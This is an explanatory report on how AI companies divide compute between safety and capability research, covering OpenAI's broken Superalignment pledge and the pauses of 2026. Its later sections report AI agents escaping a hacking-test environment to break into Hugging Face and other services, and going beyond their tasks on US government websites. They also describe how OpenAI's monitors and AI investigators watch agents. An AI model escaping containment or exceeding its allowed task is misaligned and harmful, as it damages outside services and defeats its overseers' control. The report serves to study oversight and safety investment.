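OpenAI has more compute than Anthropic, but outsiders know less about how OpenAI divides its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025, up from around 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 at the end of 2023. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent roughly $6.5 billion on cloud compute in 2025, just over 40% of OpenAI's total, although Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s by the end of that year.

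With growth this fast, a safety team that had 10% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 and received no more would have had about 0.6% two years later. Reported shares also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got 1 to 2% of the company's compute before the team closed in 2024, but OpenAI's compute has since grown several times over, and the figure covers only one team, which did only part of the company's safety research.

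OpenAI's total compute depends on whether it includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them would add around 25% to the total, and at most about 50%. If safety research had 5% of the smaller total, it would have 4% of a total that was 25% larger. OpenAI shares in the revenue from those chips but doesn't control them, so it couldn't move them to safety research. Safety's share of the smaller total is therefore the better measure of the company's choices.

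Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of around four million Nvidia H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025, or about five million including chips it had not yet installed. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside companies as well as customers of Google's own Gemini models. Google splits the rest between Google DeepMind, its main AI research division, and other internal uses such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind and the services that run its models use slightly under half of the total.

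Meta owned roughly 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Outsiders estimate that in mid-2025 it used about half of its AI compute for frontier AI and half for systems that choose posts and advertisements. The frontier share has probably grown since then, because Meta has spent heavily on a new AI division and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". At either company, safety's share of the parent company's total compute would look tiny, mostly because video recommendations and advertisements need so many chips.

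xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It has since agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 of them, to Anthropic, along with part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI can no longer use those chips for research of either kind. The deal also shows how much a rival will pay for chips that a company might otherwise have given to its own safety teams.

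Epoch AI calls all these estimates more tentative than its usual work, and none of them separates safety research from capability research. No measurement like Anthropic's appears to be public for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Outsiders know even less about Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks the five American developers probably had the most compute of any in the world at the end of 2025, so each Chinese developer probably had less, but that doesn't show how the Chinese companies divided their compute.

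The missing figures could be higher or lower than Anthropic's, since a company might keep its split secret either to avoid embarrassment or to hide from competitors how much compute is going into its next model. Anthropic markets itself as the safety-focused company and chose to publish, so its 6% is a poor guide to the rest of the industry and may well be higher than most. Business Today notes that Anthropic wants other companies to release similar measurements, but that they have no standard method for making them.

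### Counting safety staff

AI companies have been just as reluctant to say how many people work on safety. After they declined to give figures, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to investigate. The column, published in Mint in March 2026, reported that Glass.ai had identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

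Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined that work broadly, to include aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and stopping them from harming users' mental health. It counted some people with vague job titles such as "member of technical staff", as well as temporary safety fellows and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. But it could easily have missed employees who don't describe their work online.

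OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said Glass.ai's count was too low but declined to give a better one. Anthropic said that its key teams all work on safety, and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its employees reduce AI risks as their day job. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed across the company. xAI didn't reply.

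The companies have a point about people whose work is partly safety. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be doing both safety research and product work, and a count of full-time safety staff has no category for that. Anthropic has the same problem with mixed compute. It counts mixed compute as capability work, but objects to Glass.ai's count, which may have treated Anthropic's staff in a similar way.

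Even if Glass.ai missed two out of every three safety staff, the true number would be only about 1,100, or 10% of employees. The denominator probably matters more, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If half of the employees were researchers or engineers, the 373 safety staff counted would be almost 7% of that half.

Headcount is also a poor measure of how much a team achieves. The column criticizes the fact that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how Claude should behave. But it also reports that a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the protein-folding work that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. Agents make headcount even less informative, because an alignment researcher who directs a hundred agents counts the same as a colleague who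 directs none.

Because the published figures have different denominators, it would be a mistake to rank companies by them or to read them as a trend.

| Figure | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Safety's share of Anthropic's AI research compute, July 13 to 20, 2026 | How much more compute went to mixed projects, or whether the week was typical |
| About 12% | Safety's share of the compute for Anthropic's AI-driven research in the same week | Whether agents do more safety work than people running experiments of similar size |
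| About 30,000 | Agents working at one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, August 2026 | How many of them work on safety |
| At least 73% | Share of Anthropic's 2026 compute spending that did not go to paying customers, from Gan | How much of that spending went to safety research |
| About 4.4% | Safety research's share of Anthropic's total compute, combining the 6% and the 73% | A precise share, since the two figures cover different periods and units |
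| $16 billion | OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025, from Epoch AI | How OpenAI divided it between research and customers, or between safety and capabilities |
| 373 of more than 11,000 | People whom Glass.ai identified as full-time safety staff at four companies, March 2026 | Part-time safety work, or how much compute and how many agents the staff had |

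## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI also pledged the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

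Sutskever and Leike planned for their team to first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person. The team would then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work and align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

The team also had to make sure it could trust such a researcher. It planned to train the model using other AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. The pledge was therefore an early attempt to set aside compute for automated safety research, well before agents could do much of it.

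### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI makes the pledge twice in the announcement, in slightly different words. In the opening lines, it introduces the team and dedicates 20% of the compute "we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It calls the team its main bet in basic research but expects many other teams to contribute.

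The words "secured to date" seem to limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company was growing very fast. But many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike commented that "20% of compute is not a small amount", quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

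Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's compute capacity triples every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 3, 9 and 27 in the next three, for a total of 40. If it gives alignment 20% of the first year's capacity, or 0.2 units, in each of the four years, alignment gets 0.8 units, which is 2% of the total. If it instead spreads the 0.2 units over the four years, alignment gets 0.5% of the total.

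| Reading of the pledge | Share of first year's compute | Share of fourth year's compute | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the first year's capacity, held for four years | 20% | 0.7% | 2% |
| A fifth of the first year's capacity, spread over four years | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The largest of these readings would give alignment 40 times as much compute as the smallest. The assumed growth rate has been close to the real one so far. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), gives the company's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Those figures measure electrical power, and newer chips do more calculations per watt, so compute probably grew even faster.

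A fourth reading would be more generous than the last two. OpenAI may have counted chips as "secured" if it had contracts for them, even if they wouldn't arrive for years. If its contracts in July 2023 covered 10 of the 40 units, a fifth of those 10 would be 2 units, or 5% of the 40. OpenAI didn't publish the contracts or the total that the 20% applied to, so nobody outside the company could calculate how much compute it had promised.

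OpenAI didn't publish a schedule either. In the tripling example, it could have given alignment nothing for most of the four years, then delivered all 0.8 units by lending it the whole company's chips for 11 days in the fourth year. Under the smallest reading of the promise, three days would have been enough. Saving much of the compute for later would have made some sense, because the plan called for vast amounts only once the automated researcher existed.

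The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise in its narrow sense, perhaps without doing anything unusual. A company that gave safety research 4.4% of its total compute in the fourth year, roughly the share Anthropic seems to give it now, would use more than 0.8 units in that year alone. However, Anthropic's figure covers all safety research, while OpenAI's pledge was for aligning superintelligence.

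### Requests for chips

The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gave the first detailed account of what the team received, based on about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's allocation was always far below 20%. Between reviews, researchers with new projects could ask for "flex" compute, capacity outside the budget. Company leaders routinely turned down the team's requests.

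Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others helped make the decisions, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

According to one of the sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly all of the promised compute in the fourth. All the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

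Readers can't check these accounts, and people whose requests were refused had reason to be angry. But six sources is a lot for a team that had about 25 members at the end. They also had a good reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it.

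The team did get some research done, and in December 2023 it published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Anthropic's agents worked on the same general problem in 2026 at a cost of $18,000, so at least some of the team's agenda didn't need a fifth of a large company's chips. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

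Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024. Leike explained why in a series of posts, which *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the same day. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes "struggling for compute", and that its research had become harder and harder to do.

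Leike didn't say how much compute the team had or name a product that had been given its chips. But he had co-led the team and criticised the company under his own name, so his posts are stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint.

OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. The Verge reported that John Schulman, another cofounder, would take over Leike's responsibilities. The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years.

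In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One of the team's researchers added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

How far the team fell short depends on how the pledge is read. If OpenAI's compute was tripling every year, it grew about 2.5-fold during the team's ten months, so a share of 1% to 2% at the end would equal 2.5% to 5% of what OpenAI had in July 2023. That is at most a quarter of what the team would have had if OpenAI had reserved the full 20% from the start. But if the promise meant 5% a year, the team was getting between half and all of it. The old chips make the comparison less favourable to OpenAI if the sources were counting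 chips rather than the work they could do.

Murati's reported response to Leike is harder to reconcile with a plan to deliver the compute later. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had expected most of the compute to arrive in the fourth year, she probably would have said so. The smaller readings of the pledge were realistic, so Murati seems to have understood it as a much larger commitment.

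The effect on the research depends on the compute elasticity. If the elasticity was 0.5, a team with 1% to 2% of the company's compute would progress at 22% to 32% of the pace it would have with 20%. If the elasticity was only 0.1, because the team mainly needed ideas, the team would still progress at 74% to 79% of that pace. Leike's complaint suggests that people on the team thought the loss was large.

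### OpenAI's replies

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's posts by thanking him and saying the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. Two months later, in a US Senate letter to Altman (2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage safety research was getting if not.

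Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). In a post the next day, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had committed "at least 20%" of those resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as it had said the previous July.

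That is partly right, because OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never clearly promised the whole 20% to Superalignment. The distinction was convenient for OpenAI by July 2024 because the Superalignment team no longer existed.

But Altman's version also changed what the compute was for. The 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligence, which the announcement described as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on problems such as misuse, bias and disinformation. If that existing work counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target without giving any more compute to aligning superintelligence.

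Kwon's letter still limited the 20% to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but Altman's post dropped that limit. Taken literally, his version promised a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which by 2024 was much more than a fifth of what it had in July 2023. His version was also looser about what the compute was for. Neither man said how much compute safety research had used, which would have settled most of the argument.

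OpenAI disputes one part of the New Yorker account, the belief among the team's researchers that the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money.

### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Several people who knew about the team testified under oath, but the trial added very little to what was known about the pledge. According to ABC News, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI.

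Sutskever testified in May that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", as reported in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). But press accounts of his testimony include no compute figures. He also helped OpenAI's side by explaining why it had needed a for-profit company: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." On that view, Superalignment depended on the commercial business it was competing with for chips.

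Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products while she was there. OpenAI's lawyers asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Her testimony supports Leike's general complaint, although she was on a different team and the Exedra's report doesn't mention any refused requests for compute.

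According to the same report, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her team and Superalignment. The witness or the reporter was probably mistaken about Superalignment, because Fortune had reported the end of that team in May 2024.

An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk's lawsuit wasn't about OpenAI's promise on compute, so the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI kept it.

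### Why did the team get so little?

The commercial explanation is that giving compute to Superalignment would have reduced OpenAI's sales. Friar writes that the company's revenue directly tracks its available compute, and gives annual recurring revenue of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. That is an average of about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. A fifth of the 2023 capacity was 0.04 gigawatts, which at that rate corresponded to about $400 million of the year's $2 billion.

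The real cost would have been higher if OpenAI had taken the compute from serving paying customers, since only some of its chips did that, and lower at first if it had taken the compute from research on the next model. The fact that Friar's two sets of numbers rise together also doesn't prove that one caused the other. But Friar says OpenAI believes that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and money faster, and executives who believed this had an obvious reason to refuse Superalignment the compute.

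Commercial motives may also explain why OpenAI made the promise. According to the New Yorker, Altman had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research before he came to favor an in-house team in the spring of 2023. Leike said the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". A company gets that benefit as soon as it announces the pledge, because researchers who care about safety join or decide to stay. It then has to provide the compute every quarter, when other teams want the same chips.

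The pledge's vagueness made it easier to break, since the team couldn't point to an amount it was owed in a given quarter. But vagueness doesn't explain why managers refused to give the team more compute, because the wording would have allowed that too.

The fight over Altman's job in November 2023 probably made it harder for the team to get compute. Sutskever, who was on the board, voted to fire Altman and told him so. After most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after this. The team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

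Another source disagreed and said the problems had been there from the beginning. Both accounts can be true, since a team that was short of chips in September could have an even worse shortage in January. But if the sources are right that the team never came close to 20%, the conflict can't be the main cause of the shortfall, because the team also didn't get the compute in the more than four months before the crisis, with Sutskever in charge. The conflict shows that the team's allocation depended on the standing of one executive. A rule that fixed the share, as some people now propose, would have mattered most after he lost that standing.

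Perhaps OpenAI didn't have enough chips for any of its teams. It relied on a single compute provider in 2023, and Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview from 2026, Brockman says the problem in the field is "too much opportunity", because almost any mathematically sound idea starts to give good results if someone puts in the engineering and the compute. With so many promising ideas, every team wants more compute than it can get.

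A compute shortage explains why OpenAI had to refuse someone, but not why it refused a team to which it had publicly promised compute, or why most of that team's compute was on the oldest cluster. The shortage is also compatible with the commercial explanation, because managers only have to choose between safety and revenue when there isn't enough compute for both.

OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted that the team's research would work. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman stressed rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe. Altman later told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff".

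Someone who held those views could have refused the requests in good faith. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that would be 20,000, or 800 for each of the 25 people on the team, and they may not have had enough good experiments to use them all. With 1% to 2% of the compute, they had 40 to 80 each. The refused requests show that they wanted more than this, but not that they could have used ten times as much.

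Doubts about the agenda fit the timing less well. OpenAI published the agenda and the pledge on the same day, and its chief scientist co-led the team. If the leaders changed their minds within a few months, they didn't announce it, and Altman was still saying the commitment stood in August 2024. Their preference for work with quick feedback is also hard to separate from commercial pressure, because testing the next model helps OpenAI sell it.

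OpenAI could help separate these explanations by releasing its quarterly budgets and flex compute decisions for every team. If it turned down product teams just as often, the shortage would be the best explanation. If it turned down all speculative research, including work on capabilities, the team suffered from the same preference for the main product that other researchers at OpenAI later described. If it approved speculative capability research but refused speculative safety research, that would be much stronger evidence for the commercial argument, or for doubts about safety research in particular.

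Without those records, commercial pressure looks like the most important cause, because it explains both the low share and the poor chips. The other explanations mostly describe what made that pressure easier to give in to.

That judgement is based on ten months at one company, and mostly on accounts from people who were unhappy with the result. The case is better evidence about promises than about incentives in general. A public pledge and a cofounder's support weren't enough to protect a share of compute that nobody had defined and outsiders couldn't check.

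Leike could also resign and say publicly that his team was short of chips. An automated alignment researcher in the same position would just have got less done, and outsiders might never have heard about the shortage.

### OpenAI's later safety teams

At the end of 2024, OpenAI dissolved another safety team, Campbell's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none that would let her focus on the same work, and left.

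When the New Yorker reporters asked to interview people at OpenAI who worked on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told them OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as Tech Brew also reports.

An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon gave a very different account. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, roon wrote that the alignment team still exists, that roon is on it, and that it is one of the company's largest and most "compute rich" research programmes. Its members look for deceptive behaviour, train models to confess to misbehaviour, and supervise the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In roon's view, this work is as relevant to existential safety as Superalignment's was.

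Mowshowitz accepts that the work is worth doing but thinks most of it improves current models and their near-term successors. He doubts it is a workable plan for aligning superintelligence. If he is right, OpenAI kept the alignment research that helps its products and dropped the longer-term goal, as we would expect from commercial incentives. But roon has a point that the original team also studied current models, because they were the only ones it had.

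OpenAI also kept a preparedness team, which works on severe risks from its models. In February 2026, it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI publishes its safety framework and model evaluations, but declined to tell TechCrunch about its current approach to aligning AGI. In September, it paused training of its most capable models to do safety and security work, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

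OpenAI hasn't published the alignment team's share of its compute, so roon's description is hard to compare with the 20% pledge. A team could have a lot of compute and still have a tiny share of the company's total. For example, 2% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity would be 0.038 gigawatts, about as much as the 20% of its 2023 capacity that it promised to superintelligence alignment.

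## Did companies move compute to safety once the risks were visible?

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI didn't catch the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. The company's monitoring didn't yet cover every training run or test in which models could use tools.

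The months since then are a rough test of the commercial argument. If revenue and rivalry determine the split between capability and safety research, companies should have continued their capability work even after the danger became obvious, whereas if companies respond to risk, they should have given up some of that work.

This test is imperfect because a public accident also changes the commercial incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and the US government had just kept most customers from using one model from each company. Even a company that cared only about money would have responded. So it matters how much the companies gave up, and whether they moved the compute to safety research or just to other capability research.

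### OpenAI's pauses

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of research to decide whether that work could safely resume. It had a second reason to worry on August 7, when tests suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended computer systems on its own.

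OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The company said that meeting the new security standards had also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

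In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* says the pause followed incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks on US federal government websites. By November the company had also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers.

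A pause slows some capability research, but it doesn't give safety researchers more resources unless they get the chips it frees. In August, the new security restrictions cut back one kind of experiment on Astra-class models, but similar experiments on other models made up for most of the drop. Most of the compute therefore probably stayed with the same kind of research.

Many OpenAI projects had to move to more secure environments before they could restart, and the company moved safety and alignment projects first. This was a real change, since the Superalignment team had spent its ten months asking for spare chips and mostly not getting them, but the advantage lasts only until the other projects have moved.

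### The cost of watching the agents

OpenAI also started monitoring much more of its own research. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which look at the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes.

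OpenAI's monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. It uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. That is much less than the 20% of total compute that many people remember from the company's 2023 pledge, and it goes to monitoring rather than research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its compute it monitors. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

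Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a broader figure in an interview with MIT Technology Review at the end of September. According to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Chen said OpenAI had moved 5% to 10% of its compute from training to safety, a category in which he included monitoring.

If that means 5% to 10% of total compute, it is a large shift, since Anthropic's safety research was using only about 4.4% of the company's total compute in July. The company in the earlier example gives capability research 50% of its total compute and safety research 5%. Moving ten percentage points, the top of Chen's range, from capability research to safety research would triple the compute for safety. At a compute elasticity of 0.5, safety research would go 73% faster and capability research 11% slower.

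However, monitoring could account for all of the 5% to 10%. Monitoring would take 5% of OpenAI's total compute if the inference it covers makes up a quarter of that total, and 10% if it makes up half. Even a quarter would be a lot, but reinforcement learning uses a great deal of inference because a model has to attempt each task many times. Chen may also have meant 5% to 10% of the compute for training. If training used half of the company's compute, that would be 2.5% to 5% of the total.

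Monitoring also fits the commercial argument better than most safety work, because OpenAI can't safely run its research agents without it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far people can trust their monitoring. A company in that position would pay for monitoring to keep its capability research going, and it would have to spend more whenever it ran more agents, even if its alignment team never got more compute.

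Still, OpenAI could have used this compute to train models, and it had not been spending it on monitoring before the break-in. The New York Times reported that employees had warned executives, including Greg Brockman, months before the break-in that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models properly during training. A spokesperson replied that the company recognises the need to move faster, and that it has slowed development and held back models that didn't meet its safety bar. If the report is right, OpenAI acted on the risk after outsiders could see it, not when its employees first pointed it out.

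### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic had been talking about slowing down for longer but was slower to act alone. In June, it called for a way for leading companies and governments to slow or pause development together (Quartz, 2026). In mid-August, a few days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report as evidence. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down.

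On November 30, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report on WPXI, says that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic is also holding back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

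Part of this work protects Anthropic's business. Better security makes it harder to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which a thief could use to compete with the company. Anthropic would want to prevent such theft even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's race model, which gives a rough estimate, falling six weeks behind an equal rival lowers a company's chance of winning from 50% to about 47%. That is a real loss when the prize is enormous, but the company would still have a nearly even chance of winning.

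A later start to training doesn't delay dangerous AI by the same amount. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives. In December the group's forecasters modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay.

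A small effect makes sense because pretraining is only one part of capability research. While one large run is on hold, researchers can improve existing models, test ideas on small ones and prepare a better run for January. Other companies can also keep working. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October.

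Permanently moving a small share of a company's compute to safety might do more than a pause. On Gan's assumptions, taking five percentage points of total compute from capability research would delay the end of an 18-month takeoff by about 18 days. This estimate and the one for Anthropic's delay come from different models, so they are only loosely comparable. But the permanent change would also give safety researchers more compute every month, while Anthropic's delay helps them only to the extent that the company uses the extra time.

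### A two-week head start for safety research

Under Anthropic's other new rule, the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety researchers can use it immediately. Amodei calls this an experiment, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

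The better the new model is, the more time capability researchers lose by waiting for it. If it makes research 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so researchers who wait 14 days lose about 2.3 days of progress. If they waited 60 to 90 days, they would lose 10 to 15.

The longer wait would also change which agents do capability research. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, about seven weeks apart. If it trained a new frontier model that often and its capability researchers had to wait 60 days to use each one, they would always be at least one model behind its safety researchers.

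The 14-day wait helps safety teams less than it seems to, because they could have used the new model immediately under the old rules too. They get more done only if Anthropic also gives them the compute that capability researchers would have used to run it. Otherwise, the rule slows capability research a little and leaves the pace of safety research unchanged.

Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic decides for itself which projects count as safety work. This matters for research that serves both safety and capabilities. A team that trains agents to report their results truthfully could probably call that alignment research, even though the training would soon make the agents better at capability research too.

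### Slowing down while speeding up

Three and a half weeks before Amodei announced the delay, METR had reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR based this on about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and on interviews with employees. It credited the speedup mostly to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. It also found no convincing evidence that Anthropic would run short of training compute, compute for experiments, data or new algorithms within the next year, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

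METR's report shows that Anthropic was moving very fast in the weeks before and after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. METR cautioned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks, in which case its figure would overstate overall progress. The report can't show whether the delay worked, because its data end before the training run was due to start.

A six-week delay is small compared with a doubling in speed. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it won't, and Anthropic then went twice as fast as a year earlier for the other 46 weeks, it would still make 77% more progress over the year than at the old pace.

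METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This was probably the report Anthropic had used to argue that it didn't need to slow down. If so, people outside the company were judging that argument while underestimating Anthropic's pace.

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He defended the company's decision to redact most of METR's strongest evidence, writing that publishing it would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons could be sincere, but since they lead to the same decision, the redactions are little evidence of which mattered more.

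### A response to risk, or good timing?

OpenAI's pause suggests that companies don't always put revenue first. The company was facing strong competition and a possible share sale, and it had told investors not to expect a profit before 2030. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

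Anthropic's delay is also some evidence, because no accident at the company forced it and Anthropic went ahead without the agreement between companies that it had asked for in June. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company may have had other reasons for waiting, but losing that much of its lead would have been a larger sacrifice than six weeks.

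Both companies also said they would do more if necessary. OpenAI promised to slow or stop development whenever it found an unacceptable safety risk it couldn't guard against. Pachocki wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

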